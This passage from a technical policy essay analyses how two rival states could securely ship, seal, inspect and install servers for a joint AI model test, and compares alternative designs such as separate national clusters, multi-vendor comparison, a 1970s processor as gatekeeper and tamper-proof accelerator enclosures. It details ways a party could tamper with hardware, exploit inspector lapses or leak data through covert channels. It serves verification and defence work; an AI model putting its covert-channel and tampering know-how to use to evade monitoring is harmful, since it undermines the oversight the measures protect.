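4. The seal's terminal failed, and technicians brought in a back-up that nobody had declared authenticated.
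5. One of the room's two cameras froze for a few minutes. For at least part of the time, a single inspector was watching several hosts.

The inspectors reviewed the footage and declined to confirm that all the material was accounted for. The hosts were confident that nobody could have diverted any, and asked the treaty's commission to review the incident. Both positions seem reasonable, since the hosts' mistake was probably innocent but the inspectors could not show that it was.

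The exercise's written procedures were extremely detailed, but many participants did not know them well, and some relied too heavily on a shorter checklist. The pandemic had also prevented the teams from meeting beforehand. The organizers concluded that teams need to prepare most thoroughly for moving and sealing the containers, because a failure there is hard to correct by repeating the step. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration (2017), the 2006 exercise at the Pantex plant had similarly shown the importance of preparing for abnormal events and having a clear chain of command on site.

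### Between the draw and the seal

Servers are exposed between the draw and the sealing, as the randomly chosen seals were in the 2010 exercise, but for longer. If the states draw all 36 at once and take an hour to tag and seal each one, the last server waits more than four working days. During that time everyone in the warehouse knows which servers were drawn, but not yet which of them will go to the site.

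The states could draw one server, seal it and only then draw the next. They would have to repeat the commit-and-reveal procedure 36 times, which is slower than shuffling the whole list once. But nobody would know which server was next until the previous one was in its crate, and the gap after each draw would shrink to the time it takes to wheel the server to the bench. The rest of the stock would have to stay behind two locks overnight.

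A server can also be swapped or altered at the site after the last seal is removed and before the rack is closed. The states should install one server at a time and leave the rest sealed. Once a server is running, they can also use what Harack and colleagues call liveness pings, which require the server to answer a cryptographic challenge every few seconds. That leaves little time to modify it unnoticed. The pings don't protect a server that is switched off, and they fail if someone has copied the chip's key.

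The evaluators in Jülich wanted at least two inspectors present at all times. Suppose each of the sixteen servers goes through eight handovers, and a lone watcher has a 1% chance of missing something at each. The chance of at least one lapse is then about 72%. With two watchers whose lapses are independent, it falls to about 1.3%. But the same commotion may distract both, so the true figure would be higher. The hosts in Jülich objected that more people in the room made it harder to see what anyone was doing. Two watchers from each state and a short list of who may enter is probably a good compromise.

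After their 2009 exercise, Norway and the United Kingdom questioned whether a host would exploit such lapses, since it could not have predicted them and they were unlikely to recur. Their reasoning is somewhat reassuring for a warhead, because stealing its core takes planning, but less so for a server, because a technician could carry a prepared part for weeks and wait for any lapse.

### Cables, switches and the cart

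The draw covers only servers, but a working installation also needs network switches, cables, racks, power units and assembly tools. If the states buy these separately, a saboteur could tamper with a switch instead of a server. If a large model runs across several servers, the switch carries the traffic between them, and any traffic the servers do not encrypt is exposed.

Switches contain processors and firmware, so they need the same joint draw, tags, sealed crates and acceptance test as servers. They are easier to sample because the site needs so few. If it needs two and B takes eight others apart, A's best chance of getting an altered switch installed unnoticed is about 8%, compared with 39% for the servers. This assumes that the stock is large and that B recognizes any alteration it sees.

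For everything else, simplicity helps more than sampling. The states can choose bare metal racks and, wherever the distances allow, plain cables with no electronics in the connectors, and they can X-ray every cable. Harack and colleagues warn that small devices are easy to hide, and that showing a building contains no unmonitored transmitter means ruling out all the hardware in it, not only the network equipment. That search is much easier in a room with few objects.

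Tools and trolleys need rules too. In Jülich, the inspectors could not rule out that someone had attached material to the unchecked cart. The inspectors also brought a storage device that the hosts plugged into an authenticated terminal, which the organizers called a serious breach. The exercise did have a sensible safeguard, an identification tag on equipment that both sides had verified. A and B could put such a tag on every screwdriver, cable and trolley, and keep anything without one out of the room.

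### Spares, repairs and updates

The example includes four spare servers, drawn at the same time as the others, so that the states don't have to go back to the vendor if a server fails. By then B may have finished examining its eight, and A may have had months alone with the 364 servers that the states left behind. A could alter all of them, and B could not rely on its clean laboratory results to rule out tampering with the replacement.

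The spares also have to stay in dual custody until the test is over. Under Brotz's rule about sole control, a spare that has spent a week in one state's storeroom counts as that state's equipment. If the spares run out, it would be safer to run the test on fewer servers than to accept a replacement from outside the draw.

The same reasoning applies to parts, because a technician who fits a new memory module from the vendor's service stock brings in something that neither state has drawn, tagged or examined. Replacing the whole server is simpler. If the states have no spare server left, then with both present, they can take the part from a failed server in the same draw and repeat the acceptance test.

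Firmware updates are harder to deal with. Each server's certificate lists the hashes of the firmware that the states accepted, so after an update the certificate no longer matches the server. An update is also the easiest way for a vendor to change all sixteen servers at once, with a valid signature. But refusing every update could leave the servers open to a flaw that the vendor has since announced.

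The states should probably freeze the firmware at the draw, except to fix a serious flaw that affects the test. For such a fix, they could insist on the same version that ordinary customers receive, try it on a spare, and put every updated server through the firmware, attestation and performance stages again. They would also need new reference hashes. Baker and colleagues suggest that when neither side can rely on the designer's values, the two could create their own by emulating a correct start-up on confidential computing hardware. The states would then not have to trust the vendor's hashes, but they would first need a machine they both trust for the emulation. Matching hashes would show only that the servers run the new firmware, not that it is harmless. If the weights or questions are already loaded, the states should finish or abandon the test before updating anything.

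### Bribed inspectors and obliging vendors

Even with two of its own members present as inspectors, the team in Jülich did not want to rely fully on their account, because they might have been distracted, or "perhaps coerced or bribed" into helping. B should be just as cautious about its escorts and examiners, since the people whose word B most needs are the ones A would most like to recruit.

Norway and the United Kingdom noticed a milder version of this problem. Their hosts and inspectors became friendlier as they worked together, which helped build trust but had to be managed to preserve their professional detachment. A four-week acceptance test is long enough for friendships to form. B could rotate its staff and have people who never meet A's team compare the seal photographs a second time. It could also occasionally add a photograph of a disturbed seal to the set to check whether the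 examiners report it.

A's side could cooperate on a larger scale. Baker and colleagues consider cases where a government organizes collusion among the designers, manufacturers, operators and users of AI hardware. They point out that this rules out many of the usual ways to gain assurance, which rely on at least one of those companies being honest. For each check in the table, B should ask whether it would still work if everyone under A's influence were lying. B's own seals, photographs and laboratory would still work, but the vendor's parts list and signed firmware hashes would not. Attestation would work only if nobody had copied the keys.

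### What a disturbed seal means

A broken seal on arrival has at least three possible explanations. Someone may have tampered with the server, the seal may have come loose or been damaged by accident, or a state may have broken it deliberately to void the test. A would have that motive if it expected its model to fail, and B if it expected the model to pass.

The IAEA deals with this ambiguity routinely. The anthropologist Weichselbraun writes in *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* that the agency uses about 22,000 metal seals a year and that some come back showing the effects of radiation, bad weather or accidents. The agency has an error code for an inspector's badly tied knot. Its technicians consider the seal robust because nobody has defeated it, but Weichselbraun quotes Johnston's objection that a defeated seal is, by definition, one whose defeat went undetected.

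She also shows how much politics affects the way people interpret a broken seal. In July 2004 Iran removed IAEA seals from centrifuges, with little public outcry. In August 2005 it notified the agency and cut seals at a uranium-conversion plant. The IAEA's board held an emergency meeting within days, and observers widely took the removal as a sign of defiance. Nobody disputed in either case that Iran had removed the seals, whereas A and B might disagree about who damaged a crate seal.

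Suppose an opened crate has a 70% chance of showing a disturbed seal, and an unopened one a 2% chance. If B believed beforehand that one crate in a hundred had been opened, a disturbed seal should raise its estimate that this crate was opened to about 26%, or to about 80% if it had believed one in ten. Two honest analysts could therefore see the same photograph and recommend opposite responses. Before the shipment, the states should agree on how they will respond to each kind of damage, without requiring anyone to decide who caused it.

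### Why the states can't reject everything

At the same 2% rate, 1 in 50 untampered seals looks disturbed on arrival. If each of the 36 servers has one seal and none has been tampered with, the chance that all 36 look undisturbed is 0.98^36, or about 48%. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore about 52%.

If any disturbed seal voided the whole shipment, the states would need a little over two shipments on average to get one through, even with no tampering, and would use about 75 servers. The first three attempts would all fail about one time in seven. Worse, either state could block the test indefinitely by scratching one seal per shipment, and nobody could tell the scratches from accidental damage.

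Ignoring single disturbed seals would be no better, because a saboteur could then open one crate without prompting a response. The workable rules lie between these extremes.

**Replacing the server** is quick and cheap. The states should expect 0.4 false alarms among the twenty crates that travel to the site, and the chance of needing more than four spares is about 1 in 26,000. But if the states only replace the server, they learn nothing about what happened. A saboteur who is caught loses one server and can try again, and a state can force a spare into use by damaging a seal.

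**Examining the rejected server destructively** makes tampering and spoiling riskier. If A opened the crate to alter the server, the examiners may find the alteration. If A only wanted to bring in a spare, it has handed over one more server from the draw for examination. The examination can also be faster than one in B's laboratory, because the immediate question is what has changed since the server was recorded at the warehouse. Comparing its boards, X-rays and firmware with those records should give most of the answer. A and B should examine the server together, and the remains should stay at the site. Otherwise B could damage seals to collect extra accelerators that export rules would normally deny it.

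**Escalating** suits cases that a single examination does not settle. Baker and colleagues list a series of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence that a state has broken rules on AI. Adapted to a disturbed crate, they might look like this:

1. *Clarification.* Both escorts explain the damage, using the log of stops, weather and handling.
2. *Focused investigation.* The inspectors check the server more closely, along with the others that travelled beside it. The IAEA does something similar when it takes a nuclear facility's inventory again, which is slow and expensive.
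3. *More intrusive checks.* The states jointly take the server apart, and perhaps one of its neighbours.
4. *A pause.* Nobody loads weights or questions until the states have an explanation.
5. *A partial penalty.* The state responsible for the crate at the time pays for the lost server, or gives up its free rejection.

Pauses are a much better option here than in the cases Baker and colleagues consider, because sixteen empty servers can wait in a locked room, while turning off a country's AI data centres during an investigation could be extremely expensive. B should use pauses freely, as long as the agreement sets a time limit so that neither state can use one as a veto.

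The acceptance test described earlier halts if two or more crates fail the seal check. If 1 in 50 seals fails without tampering, this would happen to about 6% of untampered shipments with one seal on each crate, and about 19% with two. A halt must therefore start an investigation, not void the shipment or imply an accusation.

Partial penalties are meant to stop a state from achieving a major violation through many ambiguous ones, so the states need to count disturbed seals across shipments. If everyone is honest, they should expect about seven disturbed seals over ten shipments with 36 seals each, and the chance of fifteen or more is below 1%. Fifteen would justify a penalty even if each had a plausible excuse. This calculation depends on knowing how often seals are disturbed when everyone is honest, which the states could measure by sending a few hundred empty crates along the same route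 before the first real shipment.

Somebody still has to decide disputed cases. Baker and colleagues cite arms-control research that favours a permanent commission of qualified experts from both sides to resolve ambiguities promptly. The hosts in Jülich wanted to take their case to such a commission. A and B should appoint theirs before the draw, while neither knows whose seal will be broken.

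## Designs that depend less on the custody chain

The draw, the seals and the acceptance test are all meant to show that the sixteen servers are sound. Some researchers would rather design a test that works even if the servers aren't sound. These researchers disagree about what the states should trust instead, and each of their designs moves some of the custody work elsewhere.

### Each state trusts only its own chips

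Cankaya takes the most sceptical position in a working draft that invites corrections, arguing that researchers should largely give up on AI chips that two rivals both trust. The best evidence comes from arms control, where, by Cankaya's account, researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and failed with anything beyond extremely minimal chips. AI accelerators are far more complex, and examiners can't look inside one without destroying it. Cankaya therefore says each state should distrust any processor it did not make and assemble at home, even after an inspection.

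The design replaces the shared server with several private ones. Cankaya developed it to audit one state's data centre without confidential data leaving the building, but a joint model test could work in much the same way:

1. A, B and a neutral country each install a small computer cluster in one shielded room. The clusters come from different supply chains and share as little hardware and software as possible.
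2. The weights and the questions enter on optical fibres. Each fibre passes through a splitter, which can be as simple as strands of glass fused together, so that all three clusters receive the same light.
3. Each cluster runs the whole test.
4. The clusters compare results. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room.
5. If they agree, the result leaves on a fibre that another splitter copies to both states.

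Both states have to trust the splitters, but a splitter contains no logic, and either state can check one under a microscope. The same is true of data diodes, which let light through in only one direction, so the incoming fibres can't carry anything out.

A malicious cluster could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of the outgoing light. To prevent this, each state can put its own converter on the line to turn the light into an electrical signal and re-send it as new light on a fixed schedule. More splitters let the other state check that the converter did not change the result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* applies similar methods to all the traffic of a data centre. The designers of the system expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. In April 2026 they had a software simulation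 but no device.

This approach removes most of the conflict over who inspects the equipment last. B no longer has to authenticate a server that A might have rigged, because B gets its result from its own cluster, which it can build and check in private. A only has to make sure that nothing escapes from the room. Shipping also becomes simpler for B, which, like the NSA in 1984, has to get its own equipment into place without a rival touching it.

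The drawback is that A's weights sit on a cluster that B built, and B's questions on one that A built, so confidentiality depends entirely on the room. The room protects the weights much better than the questions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that a data centre with 200,000 accelerators could hide roughly 1,000 bits a day in faked hardware failures. A hidden channel with that capacity would take about 22 million years to copy a one-terabyte model, but less than two days to copy a 200-character question. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter in such a room. However, the room may hold only three racks, which makes extreme caution more practical than in a whole data centre.

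Comparing results can also leak a little more information. A could program its cluster to return a different result if B's questions mention a particular pathogen, and when no result came out, A would learn something about the test. A state could also make its cluster return a different result to block an outcome it didn't like. Cankaya suggests that the parties agree in advance how many faults to tolerate before they investigate.

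The design also needs a good deal of custody. Guards have to watch who enters and what they touch, sensors have to detect radio signals and sound, and inspectors have to check the wiring and sample the optical parts. Seals and hardware keys can help, but Cankaya never relies on them as the only defence. The draft leaves secure installation out of scope and lists how to power the room safely as an open question, since power lines can carry signals out. The design therefore assumes much of what a custody chain is supposed to provide.

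### Comparing machines from different suppliers

B may be unable to build a cluster that runs a large model well, but it can still compare machines it buys. Baker and colleagues suggest running computations on devices from different suppliers to detect backdoors that the suppliers did not coordinate. For example, A and B might use servers from NVIDIA and Huawei.

Duplicate machines protect much better against false results than against leaks. Suppose B puts the chance that any one server is altered at 24%, as in the earlier example, and treats the two suppliers as independent. The chance that both servers are altered is about 6%, and even then they would have to give the same false answers to go unnoticed. But the chance that at least one is altered, and might leak the questions, rises from 24% to 42%. A third supplier would raise it to 56%. If the states use duplicate machines, they therefore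 need a room that is better at preventing leaks.

Comparing the answers is also hard, because two machines that are both working correctly can disagree. Accelerators round off their sums, and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 4 and 4 to 1,000. If it adds the 4s one at a time, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 both times and ends with 1,000. If it adds the 4s together first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different chips may add in different orders. When two tokens (words or parts of words) are almost equally likely to come next, a tiny rounding difference can change which one a language model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

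Baker and colleagues identify six causes of such mismatches and think that fairly simple methods can remove all of them. The states would fix the random seeds, process the same questions together in the same batches, and agree on rules for rounding and for numbers that grow too large. They would repeat any calculation that a rare hardware fault might have spoiled. The simplest way to fix the ordering problem is to convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, where the order of addition doesn't affect the result. But this changes the model slightly, so if the converted model passes, B may wonder whether the original would have passed too.

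Cankaya would keep the original arithmetic and have the other machines reproduce its exact order of operations in software. A proof of concept does this for Qwen3 4B, a small open model, though Cankaya has not optimized it for speed. Emulating a whole AI chip would be much slower. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times, which means a one-hour test would take more than a year on the same amount of hardware.

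The states could instead settle for approximate agreement. If the model gives dangerous answers to 212 of 500 questions on NVIDIA's servers and 215 on Huawei's, the difference matters only if the limit lies between them. A cheater could then change a few answers without being caught, but not enough to turn a clear fail into a pass. This seems the most practical option for a first test, provided the states set the tolerance before they see any scores.

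### A 1970s processor as gatekeeper

Both states still have to trust whatever compares the scores and controls what leaves the room. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a device that might suit this job. Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier for warhead inspections from an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s, has 4,237 transistors and runs at about 1 MHz. Their program takes up about 4,000 bytes.

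They tested it on a cobalt-60 source, both alone and with a weak caesium-137 source added. In 150 measurements of each, the results were clearly distinct. A measurement takes two or three minutes, and the spectra were essentially as good as those from a modern detector system. The test used small laboratory sources, not warheads, but it shows that such an old processor can do the necessary arithmetic.

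Kütt and Glaser argue that the chip is easier to trust partly because it has little capacity for hidden functions. It is also implausible that someone in the 1970s planted a backdoor to defeat an inspection device that nobody had yet designed. Hobbyists and engineers have since photographed the chip, mapped its circuit and rebuilt it transistor by transistor.

The age of such a chip can partly replace a custody record. But manufacturers still produce the 6502, so a state could pass off a new, altered chip as an old one. Kütt and Glaser planned to look for ways to confirm the chip's age or origin, and to compare its circuit with the known design using X-ray microscopes. Both tasks are far more realistic for a chip with 4,237 transistors than for one with tens of billions. Old chips are also cheap enough for the states to pick one at random and take dozens of others apart.

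The 6502 could not run the model itself. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations per token. Even at one operation per clock cycle, which is much faster than it can actually work, the chip would take more than a day and a half to produce one token. The weights would also need about two million times the memory the chip can address.

The old processor could, however, control the output. If B asks 500 questions and each cluster marks every answer as safe or dangerous, each cluster's list of marks fits in 63 bytes. The old processor could compare the lists, count the dangerous answers and turn on a green or red light. It could also pass the questions to the clusters. Kütt and Glaser's device takes about 50 microseconds to record a reading and keeps one byte of each. At that speed, 200 kilobytes of questions would take ten seconds, but 140 gigabytes of weights would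 take 81 days, so the weights would have to come in through a data diode, which needs no processor.

The gatekeeper does not block other ways out. A server with a hidden radio transmitter could bypass the Apple IIe entirely. A simple gate is therefore useful only in a room that blocks every other channel, and the states still have to guard that room.

### Sealing the accelerator in a box

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) puts the boundary much closer to the chip. It proposes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds an accelerator, all its memory and a second, open-source processor. Everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through this secure processor, which can encrypt or block it. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it wipes its secrets and permanently disables the accelerator by blowing microscopic fuses.

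This design is attractive because the protection stays with the chip. Unlike a crate seal, the enclosure would respond to an intruder even if no guard noticed. The states could also accept an accelerator that neither had inspected, because a backdoor in it could not use the data connection without getting past the secure processor. The accelerator might still leak data through its power use.

Rivals would then need to trust the enclosure and the secure processor. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that each bloc could supply its own version of both. One bloc's enclosure would sit inside the other's. Data would pass through both secure processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie hope the security parts would be cheap enough, compared with the accelerator, to make this duplication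 affordable.

This design shifts custody from the delivery route to the factory. Aarne and Petrie want cameras and representatives of each major bloc at every production site, random assignment of secure processors to testing facilities, and tamper-evident packaging for every trip between facilities. Examiners would also test a small random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. This would give them a 63% chance of catching at least one compromised device if 1,000 were compromised, but only a 1% chance if ten were. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that stealing a powerful model may require compromising just one device. One in a thousand is too few for a joint test, since A has a 39% chance of success even when B examines one server in 50.

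It's also unclear whether anyone can build a good enough enclosure. Aarne and Petrie think that existing tamper protection may be inadequate and that the states may have to design a new enclosure together. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), another part of the same series, lists a tamper-evident enclosure as the first project for future work. Cankaya doubts that any enclosure will give full assurance against a highly capable state in the near future, if ever, and would post guards anyway.

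There is little public evidence from prototypes. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues described work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, but they did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* cites 2026 work by TamperSec on tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators but reports no test results.

### What happens to each custody step

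| Design | Drops | Keeps | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state trusts only its own chips | The joint draw and laboratory examination of servers | Each state's guard over its own cluster, and joint guarding of the room | Inspection of splitters, diodes, walls and power lines |
| Machines from different suppliers | Some of the checks against false results | Every check against leaks | A second draw, shipment and acceptance test, and rules for comparing answers |
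| Old processor as gatekeeper | Examination of advanced chips for the gate only | Custody of the servers and the room | Proof of the old chip's age and design |
| Sealed accelerator | Some reliance on escorts and crate seals after assembly | Random sampling and checks for tampering | Joint oversight of the factories that make the enclosure and secure processor |

The states could combine some of these designs with the custody chain, for example by putting the sixteen drawn servers in a shielded room with diodes on the incoming fibres and an old processor at the only exit. A would still have a 39% chance of getting an altered server into the room undetected, but that server would also need a way to send B's questions out. If B thought that one altered server in five could do so, its estimate of A's chance of stealing the questions would fall to about 8%. To get a similar reduction from its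 laboratory alone, B would have to examine more than 60 servers instead of eight.
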